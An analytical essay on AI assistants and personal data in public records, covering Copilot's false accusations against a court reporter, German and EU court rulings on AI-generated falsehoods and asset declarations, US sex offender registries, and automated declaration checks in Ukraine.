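Bernklau covered the German courts for years. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to see how it would present articles from his culture blog. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, the answers described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and an undertaker who exploited grieving women. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that these were all defendants in cases he had written about.

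Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) traces the error about Bernklau to the statistics that language models rely on. His byline had often appeared beside words such as "abuse" and "fraud". A human reader knows that a byline names the author, but a model can learn that a name and a crime appear together without learning how they are related. Lawyers and judges face the same risk, as heise online points out, and so do witnesses and victims. A better archive would not remove this risk, because even accurate trial reports put innocent people's names next to the crime. An assistant should therefore find the passage that identifies the defendant before it attributes an offence to anyone.

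Copilot also gave Bernklau's address, phone number and a route to his home, according to Futurism's *This seriously violates my human dignity*. A reader who believed the accusation would have known where to find him. Microsoft tried to remove the false answers, but they reportedly came back, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 770*. Blocking one answer leaves the articles and the learned associations in place, so a slightly different question may produce the same accusation.

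### The wrong company

A German business portal made a similar mistake with company records. Its software answered searches using the notices that companies must publish. It attached one notice to the wrong company, apparently because it matched them on too little identifying detail, and so falsely reported that the company lacked assets. A supplier or bank that read this might have refused the company credit.

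The operator argued that it had played no part in an automatic process. Schulte Lawyers' *Legal monitoring Q4/2024* (2024) reports that the Kiel Regional Court rejected this argument in February 2024 because the operator had chosen to use incorrectly programmed AI and had presented the results as its own. The court held the operator directly responsible for the interference with the company's rights. German law allows a court to order whoever is responsible to stop, even if they were not at fault.

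Later rulings have gone further. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction over a false claim about an association's funding that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted on its X account. The court held that AI authorship was no defence (LG Hamburg, 2025). In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm ruled on a company whose chatbot had misled consumers. MME (2026), a law firm, notes that the company would have been liable even if it had trained the chatbot only on accurate data. The Hamm court applied unfair competition law, so its reasoning may not extend to every false statement about a person.

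The case most similar to Kiel's came from Munich. When someone searched Google for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the AI-written overview began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious practices and linked it to unrelated firms. In May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court issued an interim injunction against most of the contested statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

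The overview cited a law firm's warning about one of the other firms, but the warning did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary. Developers' rules requiring models to cite sources for personal data, discussed below, help only if the cited page is about the right person. Google replied that real customers had complained online about the publisher's subscriptions and service. The overview could fairly have reported those complaints, but they did not show that the publisher was connected with the other firms.

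Software can avoid confusing companies that have similar names by matching their register numbers as well as their names. This is harder with people, because court reports often give only a name, an age and a town.

### How much a matching name proves

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether their landlord has a criminal record. Fifty people, including the landlord, have the same name, and exactly one of them has a conviction. Without other information, each is equally likely to be that person, so the chance that the landlord has the conviction is 1 in 50, or 2 per cent.

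Now suppose the landlord's birth year matches the one in the court record. The convicted person's birth year is certain to match, and each of the 49 others has a 1 in 60 chance of sharing it, so on average about 0.82 of them will match too. The chance that the landlord is the convicted person is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.82), or about 55 per cent. If the town also matches, and 1 in 100 people would share it by chance, the figure rises to about 99 per cent.

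| What matches | Innocent people expected to match | Chance that the landlord is the convicted person |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 49 | 2% |
| Name and birth year | 49 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.82 | 55% |
| Name, birth year and town | 49 ÷ (60 × 100) ≈ 0.008 | 99% |

Multiplying 60 by 100 is correct only if namesakes born in the same year are no more likely than anyone else to live in the same town, but names often cluster by family and region. If 1 in 5 of the namesakes born in that year lived in the town, instead of 1 in 100, the last figure would fall to 86 per cent, and about one match in seven would be to the wrong person. The calculation also assumes that the record is correct and the convicted person has not moved. If the person has moved, the towns will differ and an assistant might wrongly clear them.

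Even matches that are 99 per cent likely to be right produce many errors when a system answers questions on a large scale. Of a million landlords matched this closely, about 8,000 would be innocent. An assistant that had only a name and reported the conviction would be wrong 49 times out of 50, and even if it added that the match was uncertain, the user would still suspect the landlord.

Privacy rules can make it harder to match records to the right person. A court that publishes defendants' names but removes their birth dates and addresses gives the defendants some protection, but it makes other people with the same names easier to mistake for them. As a compromise, the court's system could keep birth dates private and let authorised users check only whether a date they enter matches.

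### Records that were once correct

A record about the right person can still mislead. An article written on the day of a conviction cannot report a later appeal, and a newspaper that covered a charge may never have covered the acquittal. These errors are hard to catch by checking the source, because the source contains what the assistant repeats.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the problem for search engines in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019). Four people had asked Google to remove links that appeared in searches for their names, and the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, had declined to order Google to remove them. One had come under formal investigation in the 1990s over the funding of a political party. A judge dropped the case against him in 2010, but most of the linked articles dated from when the investigation began.

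The court held that on receiving such a request, a search engine must weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information. It must consider how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how long ago it happened and what part the person plays in public life. If the public still needs the link, it may stay, but the search engine must put pages about the latest outcome at the top so that the results as a whole reflect the current legal position. It must do this no later than when the person asks, so it does not have to check every page in advance.

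The equivalent for a generated answer, which has no list to rearrange, would be to put the outcome next to the accusation, so that anyone who reads about the investigation also reads that a judge dropped it. This would suit both sides of the argument over public records, since a voter could still learn of the investigation and the man would no longer look like a suspect.

A good argument for extending the duty in this way is that a search engine only points to other people's pages, while an assistant writes the sentence itself. Oster and Busch (2026), in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's media regulators, conclude that AI answers normally count as the provider's own content. LG München I likewise refused to treat Google's overviews as leniently as German courts treat search results, because Google can compare an overview with the pages behind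 it. If a company that only lists links must show how a case ended, a company that writes its own account of the case should have to do at least as much.

The Munich ruling does not settle the point, because it was an interim decision under German law and the GDPR did not apply to the claimants, which were companies. A person may also never learn that an assistant's answers about them need correcting. Someone can search the web for their own name and see roughly what others will see, but an assistant's answers vary with the wording of the question and appear in other people's private conversations. A model's training data also cannot include an acquittal that came after training, so the model should search for the outcome before it mentions a charge. If it finds none, it can give the date of the report and add that the search found no later decision.

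Expunged records need different treatment. Adding an acquittal to an answer corrects it, but adding that a conviction was expunged still reveals the conviction, which the law meant to hide. Under the American rule from *Cox*, a newspaper that lawfully obtained the original record can probably still report it, and a voter may have good reason to know about a candidate's old fraud conviction. An employer has a much weaker claim to learn that an applicant was once convicted of shoplifting, if that conviction has been expunged.

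The assistant often will not know that a record has been expunged. The official entry disappears, but news stories and data brokers' copies remain. If an old article reports a conviction that the official register does not show, the register may be incomplete or a court may have removed the entry. For a private person, either possibility is a reason not to present the conviction as current.

### Whether a warning is enough

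OpenAI won the Walters case partly because it had warned its users. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), the judge noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. She also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a product it knew would make mistakes. She reasoned that this standard would prevent even a careful company from offering a language model. A developer that had to pay for every error might stop its model from answering questions about named people, which would make public records harder to access.

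Walters's lawyers replied that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, and that people reasonably expect facts from such a tool. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes the argument in their brief that a jury should at least decide the question. Goldman thinks the lawsuit was hopeless, but observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, no lawsuit of this kind can succeed.

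LG München I took the opposite view of warnings, rejecting Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the AI overview to a newspaper's front page, whose publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. It added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

The Munich court's reasoning fits ordinary readers better. Riehl knew the foundation, had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and checked the answer the same day. An employer going through job applications has less reason to check and may never tell the applicant why they were rejected. Holmen told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that "some think that there is no smoke without fire". An accusation can do harm even if the reader doubts it, because a parent who thinks there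 is a 5 per cent chance that a babysitter has killed a child will choose someone else.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to because the claimants sought different remedies. Walters sued for damages, which an American court could award only if it found OpenAI at fault. The Munich publishers wanted Google to stop repeating particular statements, which German law can require without finding fault. They had also reported the error to Google before going to court. A developer could reasonably have a duty to correct the mistakes it knows about without having to pay damages for every mistake.

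A general warning is also of very little use to readers, since the same notice appears beside correct and incorrect answers. The assistant would help the tenant more by describing the match, for example by explaining that the conviction belongs to someone with the landlord's name and birth year who lived in a different town. When only the name matches, the assistant should leave the conviction out and explain that it could not identify any record as the landlord's.

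## Sex offender registries in the United States

Turning down a tenant because of an entry in a sex offender registry may be unlawful, even if the entry is correct, up to date and publicly available online. Matching a record to the right person would have prevented many of the errors described above, but an AI assistant can't determine from the match what the user may do with the record.

### What the registries publish and why

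California set up the first American registry in 1947. In 1994 Congress required all states to keep registries, in an act named after Jacob Wetterling, a boy abducted in Minnesota. The same year, a neighbour murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey. He had earlier convictions for sex offences against children, which her family did not know about. *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act* (Library of Congress, 2022), a research review for the Justice Department, reports that by 1996 every state had a registry, but most were open only to the police. Megan's Law, which Congress passed that year, required states to tell the public about people on their registries, and states soon began to put the entries online.

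The current federal law, which dates from 2006, sets minimum standards for who must register, how long they must stay registered, and what the public websites show. A national website lets anyone search every state's registry at once. *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (Zgoba and Mitchell, 2021) reports that more than 935,000 people were registered at the time. Researchers distinguish registration, which gives a person's details to the police, from notification, which gives them to the public.

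States differ in how much they publish. Alaska's original law allowed the state to publish a person's photograph, date of birth, home address, workplace, vehicles, crime and sentence. The California Penal Code's *Section 290.46* (2023) keeps employers' names and anything that identifies the victim off the state's website. The website gives street addresses for people with the most serious convictions, but only the community and ZIP code for a less serious group. Some people whose victim was a close relative can apply to stay off the website.

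### Smith v. Doe

The leading decision on online registries is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Doe* (2003). Alaska's registration law applied to two men who had left prison in 1990, four years before the state passed it. The Constitution forbids states from increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it, so the Court had to decide whether registration was a punishment.

Six justices decided that the law was not a punishment. Justice Kennedy wrote the Court's opinion, which four of them joined. He deferred to the legislature, which had presented the law as a way to protect the public, and required "the clearest proof" that its effects made it a punishment. The men compared the website to the shaming punishments of colonial times. Kennedy answered that the stigma came from accurate information about a conviction, most of it already public, and that humiliation was a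 side effect of the law, not its aim. Visitors had to go to the website, find the registry and look up an entry, which he called "more analogous to a visit to an official archive of criminal records". The site did not let visitors post comments, and it warned that anyone who used the information to commit a crime could be prosecuted.

The archive comparison is hard to reconcile with the Medico case, in which the Court treated a central summary of scattered convictions as a new intrusion on privacy. The two cases raised different legal questions, but the facts about searching are much the same. A registry also contains information that a court archive does not, such as a person's current address rather than the one at the time of trial. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's page *Smith v. Doe* adds that a registry can list the type of vehicle a person drives.

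Justice Souter agreed with the result but thought the case was close. The state had selected some convictions from its records and broadcast them with a warning, and he wrote that "selection makes a statement". Justice Stevens, who had written the Medico opinion, dissented. He argued that a severe burden is a punishment if the state puts it on everyone convicted of certain crimes and nobody else. He would still have let Alaska publish entries for crimes committed after the law passed, as part of the offender's sentence.

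Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Breyer, objected in dissent that people could not shorten their time on the registry even if they proved they had reformed. A court had given one of the two men custody of a daughter, partly because psychiatric evaluations put his risk of reoffending very low, but Alaska could still label him a registered sex offender for life.

On the same day, the Court decided a Connecticut case that the Justice Department summarises in *Legal Decisions*. A man argued that the state should let him contest whether he was dangerous before publishing his entry. The Court rejected his claim because Connecticut listed people for their convictions alone, so an entry there is not a finding that the person is dangerous now.

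Some later courts ruled that registry laws did impose punishment. In 2008, Alaska's supreme court ruled that the state constitution barred applying the same registry law to people who committed their crimes before it was passed. In *Does v. Snyder* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that Michigan had unlawfully punished people by applying amendments passed after their crimes. Those amendments kept most registrants from living or working near schools and sorted them into tiers without assessing each person's risk. Neither ruling stops a state from publishing entries for crimes committed after its registry law takes effect.

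Kennedy's reasoning relied partly on the visitor's decision to look, which a user of an AI assistant may never make. Someone who asks an assistant who their new neighbour is may only want to know what the neighbour does for a living. If the assistant searches the web and includes a registry entry in its answer, the user learns of a conviction without having looked for one, and the comparison with a visit to an archive no longer holds.

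### Open to read, restricted in use

A state can let everyone read a registry and still limit what they do with it. The California Penal Code authorises people to use information from the state's registry website "only to protect a person at risk". It prohibits using the information for purposes relating to insurance, loans, credit, employment, education, housing, or the services of any business, unless the use protects a person at risk or another law allows it.

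Anyone who breaks these limits must pay for the actual damage and may also have to pay up to three times that amount, or a civil penalty of up to $25,000. The attorney general, a local prosecutor or anyone harmed can ask a court to stop repeated misuse of the website. Using an entry to commit a misdemeanour carries an extra fine of $10,000 to $50,000, and using one to commit a felony carries five more years in prison. Registered people can be jailed for up to six months for visiting the website, which makes it hard for them to check their own entries for mistakes.

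Solove's proposal for public records in general would work similarly. California's version is hard to enforce because a rejected tenant may never learn that the landlord checked the registry.

It is also unclear how far the exception for protecting a person at risk extends. The owner of an apartment building could say that every child who lives there is at risk. If that were enough, the ban on housing uses would prohibit very little. The California Legislature's *AB 2712* (2006), a bill about renting to registered offenders, included a clause stating that the permission to protect someone creates no duty to use the website. Such a clause would not clarify when landlords may use it.

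### Whether publication reduces crime

In *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, Prescott and Rockoff (2011) estimated the effects of registration and notification separately. They used police reports of 328,260 sex offences in 15 states that had introduced their laws at different times, and compared monthly offence rates as the laws took effect.

They also used the size of each registry to work out whose behaviour had changed. An empty registry lists no one, so any fall in crime when it is published should come from people who fear being listed in future. If the effect changes as the registry grows, the change probably comes from listed people behaving differently.

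Prescott and Rockoff estimate that an average-sized registry open only to the police reduced reported sex offences by about 13 per cent, from an average of 9.17 a year per 10,000 residents. The reduction was mainly in offences against people the offender knew, such as acquaintances and neighbours.

With an empty registry, public notification reduced offences by about 1.17 per 10,000 residents. That reduction shrank by about 0.082 for each registered person per 10,000 residents, reaching zero at about 14 registered people per 10,000 residents.

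| Registered people per 10,000 residents | Change in yearly offences per 10,000 residents after notification | Change relative to the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.17 | −13% |
| 10 | −0.35 | −4% |
| 16 (the average) | +0.14 | +1.5% |
| 30 | +1.29 | +14% |

Prescott and Rockoff suggest that the threat of publicity deters some people from a first offence, but that publicity makes a crime-free life less attractive to those already listed because it harms them socially and financially. The size of the deterrent effect is uncertain, because it fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for a separate long-term trend in each state. The harmful effect of larger registries remained. Their data covered only reported crimes, so the results could have been skewed if publicity led more victims to come forward. Prescott and Rockoff found little sign of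 this when they checked arrest rates and compared child molestation with rape.

Zgoba and Mitchell combined 18 studies and found that registration and notification laws reduced the odds of reoffending by 3.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that the laws have no effect, but their results do not rule out an effect, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a reduction of about 31 per cent to an increase of about 35 per cent. The individual studies ranged from an 82 per cent reduction to a 25-fold increase in the odds, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular law. A model with a single true effect for all the studies gave a significant reduction of 13.5 per cent. The combined sample of 474,640 people is also misleading, because 328,260 of these are offences counted by Prescott and Rockoff, not people.

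Carr (2015), in *The Effect of Sex Offender Registries on Recidivism*, used a natural experiment in North Carolina, where small differences in when people first registered determined whether they left the registry after ten years or had to stay. Carr found little evidence that staying longer reduced new sex crimes. The design makes the two groups similar, but it tests only the effect of extra years on a registry, and the first years may matter more.

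In *Smith v. Doe*, the majority defended listing people as a class partly because it considered their risk of reoffending "frightening and high". Letourneau, Levenson and colleagues (2010) followed 6,064 men convicted of sex crimes in South Carolina for an average of 8.4 years, and 8 per cent faced a new sex crime charge. The true rate of reoffending is probably higher because many victims never go to the police.

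Hanson et al. (2025) argue in *How Public Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk* that large registries make it hard to notice the minority of people who may be dangerous. The journal version (2026) covers all 45,145 people on Michigan's registry and reports that many have a very low risk of reoffending. Hanson et al. think supervision, treatment and support for high-risk people would prevent more crime. An assistant that reports an entry should therefore give the offence and the date of conviction, because the words "registered sex offender" alone suggest a danger that many of these people do not pose.

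### House prices, harassment and killings

*Public Perceptions Toward Community Management Policies for Individuals Convicted of Sexual Offenses*, a review of opinion surveys, found that about 36 per cent of community members had looked at a registry. About 63 per cent of respondents felt that registration and notification made them, their families and their communities safer.

Home buyers also react to the registries. In *Estimates of the Impact of Crime Risk on Property Values*, Linden and Rockoff (2008) used sex offenders' addresses and move-in dates to show that house prices within a tenth of a mile fell by 4 per cent on average after an offender moved in. They could not rule out that people overestimate the danger. Either way, the loss falls on neighbours who have done nothing wrong.

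Some people have used registries to find people to attack. In April 2006, a 20-year-old Canadian man shot and killed two men in Maine after finding their addresses on the state's online registry. One of the men was listed because, at 19, he had had sex with a girlfriend shortly before she turned 16.

No one knows how often people on the registries are attacked. In *Smith v. Doe*, Justice Souter cited lower courts that had recorded arson, assaults, threats, evictions and lost jobs. One of those courts found that vigilante attacks were "not common" but happened often enough to justify registrants' fear. The majority replied that the lower court had identified only one case of community hostility in the seven years Alaska's law had been in force.

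Research has not settled the dispute. The Library of Congress found that studies of harm to registrants relied heavily on surveys in which participants knew what the researchers were investigating. Most of the studies had no comparison group, so they could not show whether a person lost a job because of the registry or because of the conviction. The Justice Department office responsible for the federal registry law commissioned the review, but the review's criticisms of the methods are sound. The reviewers accept that registries may do harm and say only that the studies have not proved it.

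### Asking the police in Britain

Britain does not publish its register of sex offenders. Under the Child Sex Offender Disclosure Scheme, which police in England and Wales began to pilot in 2008, anyone can ask about a named person who has contact with a particular child. The police check their records and decide whether someone needs to know to protect the child. If so, they tell the person best placed to do that, usually a parent, in confidence. A grandparent who raises a concern might therefore hear nothing, even if the police tell the child's mother.

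An American parent can get an answer in minutes, while a British parent has to wait and rely on the police's judgment. But the British police can consider information no public website shows, such as allegations that never led to a conviction, and nobody can use the scheme to find out where all the offenders in a town live. Some American states began with rules closer to the British ones. Prescott and Rockoff note that before registries went online, some states accepted only written requests or requests about specific people.

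### Three requests to an assistant

Suppose a parent in California gives an assistant the name of a new babysitter and asks whether that person is on the registry. California bans the use of registry information for employment, which includes hiring a babysitter, but makes an exception for protecting a person at risk, in this case the child. The assistant should search the official registries and compare the photograph and date of birth before it reports a match.

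The AI system should also warn the parent not to rely on a registry search that finds no match, and advise them to check references as well. California leaves some offenders off its website, and Zgoba and Mitchell cite a New York study in which first-time offenders accounted for more than 95 per cent of sex offence arrests.

A landlord in California might upload a list of rental applicants and ask which of them are registered. This is profiling, because it screens many people for a trait, and housing is one of the purposes for which California bans use of the registry. The assistant should explain the restriction and decline the search. Someone renting out a room in a home where their own children live has a much stronger claim to the exception to this ban, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it covers the owner of a building full of families. The answer also depends on the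 state, so the assistant needs to know where the property is.

The third user asks for everyone registered in a town, with photographs and addresses. Registry websites typically let people search for all the offenders near an address, so refusing would keep very little from a determined user. The user may be a parent choosing where to live. But a list compiled by the assistant would lack the official site's warnings and updates. After a listed person moves away, anyone who goes to the old address will find a different household. The assistant could instead link to the official website and explain how to search around a home or school. If the user is studying the registry, counts by area may be enough.

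A list of addresses is also a poor guide to risk. In the police reports that Prescott and Rockoff studied, neighbours committed 2.4 per cent of sex offences, while relatives committed about a quarter and acquaintances 31 per cent. For a parent, asking about a babysitter who will be alone with the child is a more useful precaution than memorising the faces of people who live nearby.

Under contextual integrity, the three requests differ mainly in their transmission principle. The information comes from the same registry each time, but California allows its use only to protect someone at risk. The parent meets that condition, the landlord usually does not, and the user who wants the list has not given a purpose.

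People who agree with Kennedy could object that the legislature chose to make the list easy to search, and that an assistant should not make it harder. People who agree with Souter could reply that an assistant that compiles and passes on such a list is publishing it again, and that its developer is responsible for doing so. The second view is more persuasive for a list with photographs and home addresses, because the user can still get the information from the state by following a link, which takes only slightly more effort.

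## Politicians' asset declarations and the Lithuanian judgment of 2022

States publish politicians' asset declarations so that voters can check on people who control public money. That is a stronger reason for close reading than the purpose of offender registries, which is to help people protect themselves from offenders who live nearby. But declarations also contain facts about spouses and children who never ran for office. Software that compares declarations with other records can expose hidden wealth, but it can also infer private facts that nobody declared.

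### What officials declare

An asset declaration is a form on which an official lists property, savings, debts, income, gifts and outside jobs, usually once a year. It can help show whether officials own more than they could afford. Suppose an official starts the year with €40,000 in savings, earns €50,000 after tax and spends €30,000 on living costs. That leaves at most €60,000. If the official then buys a €200,000 flat without a loan, €140,000 needs explaining. An inheritance or a spouse's savings might explain it.

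A declaration can also reveal a conflict of interest. A councillor who votes on a road contract while owning shares in one of the bidders has a conflict even if they earned all their money honestly.

*Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2010) gives examples of politicians who resigned over their asset declarations. A Puerto Rican senator had to resign as the senate's vice president because his filings did not explain where he got $50,000 for a down payment on a second home. Argentina's economy minister resigned after $80,000 in cash was found in her office bathroom and she could not reconcile the money with her declaration.

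Countries have different rules about who can see politicians' asset declarations. Djankov and colleagues collected the rules for members of parliament in 175 countries as of June 2008 and found that 109 required some disclosure by law. They also requested the declarations of the speaker and the first four members in alphabetical order, to test whether the public could see them. They received completed declarations in 55 countries, but could not get them in 13 countries whose laws provided for public access.

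Some countries publish only part of what they collect. Canadian MPs had to tell an official registrar the address and value of their homes, but the public saw neither. The public could see most sources of an MP's income, but not the amounts.

### Publication and corruption

Djankov and colleagues also tested whether countries with more disclosure had better governments. They built a "universal" form with 28 categories, covering nearly everything that any country asked its MPs to declare. They then scored each country against it, with separate scores for values (what an asset or payment was worth) and sources (what the asset was, or who paid). In the average country that required disclosure, the public could see less than 15 per cent of the potentially useful information.

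The table shows how their measures related to a corruption index from 0 to 6, where higher scores mean less corruption. The figures control for national income and democracy. The figures for values and sources compare full disclosure with none.

| Measure of disclosure | Difference in corruption score |
|---|---|
| The law requires some disclosure | −0.47 |
| MPs disclose values to parliament or another official body | −1.11 |
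| MPs disclose sources to parliament or another official body | −0.54 |
| The public can obtain completed forms | +0.31 |
| The public can see values | −0.13 (not significant) |
| The public can see sources | +0.77 |

Countries with a corruption problem probably adopt declarations in response to it, so the link between confidential declarations and corruption does not show that the declarations cause it. The positive figures call for the same caution, because honest governments may be more willing to publish. Djankov and colleagues say that their results are correlations. When they also controlled for press freedom and fuel exports, the link between published sources and the corruption score held only among the more democratic countries.

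The distinction between sources and values is still useful. If who pays an MP matters more than how much, a state can protect some of the MP's financial privacy without giving up much scrutiny.

### The director who did not file

In February 2018, Lithuania's Chief Official Ethics Commission found that a man the courts call OT had broken the law by failing to file a declaration of private interests. OT, who was not a politician, directed an environmental organisation that received public money, some of it from the EU. He argued that he had no administrative powers, and that publishing the declaration would invade his privacy and that of anyone he had to name.

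The law required declarants to give their own details and those of a spouse, cohabitee or partner, including names, employers, memberships of companies and associations, gifts worth more than €150 and transactions worth more than €3,000. They also had to name relatives or other people who might give rise to a conflict of interest. The commission published most of this on its website, leaving out identity numbers and information that the law treated as sensitive, such as details of health and sex life. The website showed nothing about OT because he had not filed a declaration, but filing one would have led to publication.

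A Lithuanian court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether such publication was lawful. The Court answered in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), whose title is the commission's name in Lithuanian. The judges accepted that fighting corruption was a legitimate aim and that publication could serve it, since officials are more likely to act impartially when outsiders can see their conflicts of interest. They then asked whether Lithuania could achieve the same result with less intrusion.

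The commission argued that it had too few staff to check every declaration, so it needed the public's help. The court replied that a lack of resources can never justify interfering with fundamental rights. It also saw no sign that Lithuania's parliament had considered limiting who could read the declarations online. Naming a partner seemed to the court to go further than necessary, because the website could say "spouse" or "partner" and list that person's relevant interests. The court also did not think it strictly necessary to publish every transaction above €3,000.

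Finally, the court weighed the harm of publication against its benefit. Anyone with internet access could read the entries out of curiosity, to sell something or to plan a crime, and could combine them into a detailed picture of a family's life. The judges compared publication with a confidential declaration that the commission checked properly. They concluded that publishing most of the declaration of every head of a publicly funded body did too much harm for the extra benefit.

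Under the ruling, Lithuania may still publish a declarant's business interests and memberships, a partner's interests without the partner's name, and gifts over €150 from people other than close relatives. Whether it may do so in a given case depends on how much power the declarant has, so a minister who awards large contracts can expect less privacy than OT. The court added that the balance between privacy and disclosure may vary by country, depending on how widespread corruption is.

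The court's reasoning is weakest in its comparison with a well-run confidential check. It told Lithuania to give the commission the means to check declarations, but it had no evidence that such checks catch as much as journalists and rivals do. Djankov and colleagues found no consistent link between confidential disclosure and better government. Their correlations cannot prove the court wrong, but they are a reason to doubt that confidential checks are an adequate substitute for public disclosure.

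### What a partner's name reveals

Lithuania's law already barred the commission from publishing data about anyone's sex life. But a partner's first name usually indicates the partner's sex, so the two names together can show that the declarant lives with someone of the same sex. Readers could therefore work out the declarant's sexual orientation even though the form had no box for it.

The GDPR generally prohibits processing data about sexual orientation, health, religion and several other sensitive subjects, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The court held that the prohibition also covers publishing data that indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the prohibition by publishing the clues and letting readers infer the rest.

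A developer cannot protect people just by removing sensitive fields from a record, because the remaining fields can reveal the same information. A €4,000 payment to a fertility clinic, listed as a financial transaction, can reveal something about a person's health, and so can membership of a religious charity, listed as an outside interest, about their beliefs. An AI system can draw such inferences across thousands of declarations in minutes. It can also get them wrong, for example by mistaking a sister who shares the house for a partner. The person then has to deny a claim about their private life that appears in no record.

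Replacing a name with "spouse" only partly protects the person's identity from a system that can search other sources. If the declaration shows that an official's spouse part-owns a small company, the system may find the name in a register of company owners.

Taken literally, the ruling could make a wedding announcement sensitive data. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a legal commentary, calls the court's interpretation very broad and predicts a significant impact on organisations that process personal data. An assistant can reasonably tell a user the name of a minister's husband if the couple appear together at official events. Searching every declaration for officials with same-sex partners uses the same kind of fact, but it screens people for a sensitive trait and provides no evidence of corruption.

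### The Polish councillor

The European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint similar to the one in the Lithuanian case in *Wypych v. Poland* (2005). The Strasbourg court is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Andrzej Wypych won a seat on the town council of Kwidzyń in 2002. A few months later, a new law required councillors to declare their savings, property, income, businesses and larger loans, and any movable item worth more than 10,000 zlotys. The declarations went online without the addresses of councillors' homes and other real estate.

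Wypych refused to file his asset declaration and lost his monthly allowance of 1,190 zlotys. He said burglars would learn from the declaration what he owned, and that hiding his address was pointless because people in a small town know where their councillors live.

The court unanimously rejected his complaint as manifestly ill-founded. It reasoned that he had chosen to stand for election and that voters had a legitimate interest in councillors' finances. It thought the declarations could work because they were comprehensive, and that the duty to declare "would have no practical importance" if the declarations were not available online. It also approved of including property a couple owned jointly, because councillors could otherwise hide assets by buying them in a spouse's name.

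The judgments differ partly because of their facts. Wypych was an elected politician, while OT ran an organisation. The Polish law concerned what a couple owned, while the Lithuanian website also named partners, relatives and acquaintances. The Strasbourg court also gives states some room to choose their methods, whereas EU law allows only what is strictly necessary.

The courts still disagreed about the value of publication. The Strasbourg court thought easy access made declarations useful, while the EU court in Luxembourg thought it caused much of the harm. In its reasoning, the Strasbourg court did not discuss burglary, one of Wypych's main worries. It was also reassured that the authorities did nothing further with the data beyond tax checks. That was a better safeguard in 2005, when few readers could combine a declaration with dozens of other records.

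### Automated checks in Ukraine

Ukraine's experience shows how hard it is to check declarations on the scale that the Luxembourg judges had in mind. The National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) receives more than 600,000 a year, and UNN's *Not everyone will be checked* reports that the agency's head admitted it lacks the resources to check them all. It completes about 1,000 full verifications a year, or roughly one for every 650 declarations. The system may soon grow. Sukhov's (2026) *Ukrainian parliament passes bill to strengthen asset disclosure rules for security officials* reports that parliament passed a bill in November 2026 that would make most top officials of the security service file public declarations.

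Software gives each declaration a risk rating, and the agency sends those with the highest ratings for full verification (NACP, 2025). A separate automated check compares the declaration with state registers and uses formulas to look for signs of unexplained wealth. For 2024, 241,284 declarations passed this check, or 40 per cent of those suitable for it. For each of the three previous years, the share was between 24 and 28 per cent.

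The agency thinks the rise may reflect greater honesty, but it also credits a new tool that fills in parts of the form automatically. If the tool takes its data from the registers that the software later checks, a pass shows only that the form matches the registers, and an official who has hidden a house abroad could easily pass.

The case of Herman Halushchenko, a former minister of energy and justice, set off a public dispute over that limit in 2026. His declarations for 2021 and 2024 both passed the automated check. Anti-corruption investigators allege that a criminal group laundered $12 million for him and his family between 2021 and 2025. Sichevliuk, of the campaign group Transparency International Ukraine, writes that the alleged scheme used offshore companies whose official owners were his former wife and four children. His 2024 declaration listed the children but none of their assets.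 Halushchenko told a court that godparents and family friends had paid for his son's Swiss school, which costs up to $200,000 a year.

The NACP replied in its *Statement of the National Agency on Corruption Prevention* (2026) that the automated check only helps people fill in the form, and that passing it does not confirm that a declaration is accurate. The agency said it had never carried out a full verification of the minister and had no legal means of obtaining records directly from foreign registers.

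Borovyk of Transparency International Ukraine answered that passing the automated check does have consequences. Under the agency's procedure, senior officials' declarations get priority for full verification unless they have passed it. The agency says every declaration that passes has a low risk rating, but Borovyk quotes an OECD report, according to which about 13,600 high-risk declarations had passed by December 2024.

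Borovyk has the better argument. A weak check does little harm when it only helps people fill in forms, but it does harm if it removes a minister from the queue for human review. The agency is probably right that its staff could not have searched the offshore registers, but they could have asked how the family paid for the school, as journalists did using open sources. The full verification began in March 2026, four months after parliament dismissed Halushchenko, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NACP verifies declaration of former minister of justice and energy Halushchenko*.

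Full verification finds problems in most of the declarations selected for it. NACP (2026) reports that officials found false information worth a total of 3.8 billion hryvnias in 505 of the 970 declarations they verified in 2025. NACP's *Full verification of declarations* (2026) reports that in the first seven months of 2026 they found some violation in 486 of 489, and signs of false information in 283. These figures suggest that the selection process rarely sends inspectors a declaration without problems, but they don't show how many false declarations the software passes. To estimate that, the agency would have to verify a random sample of the passed declarations by hand.

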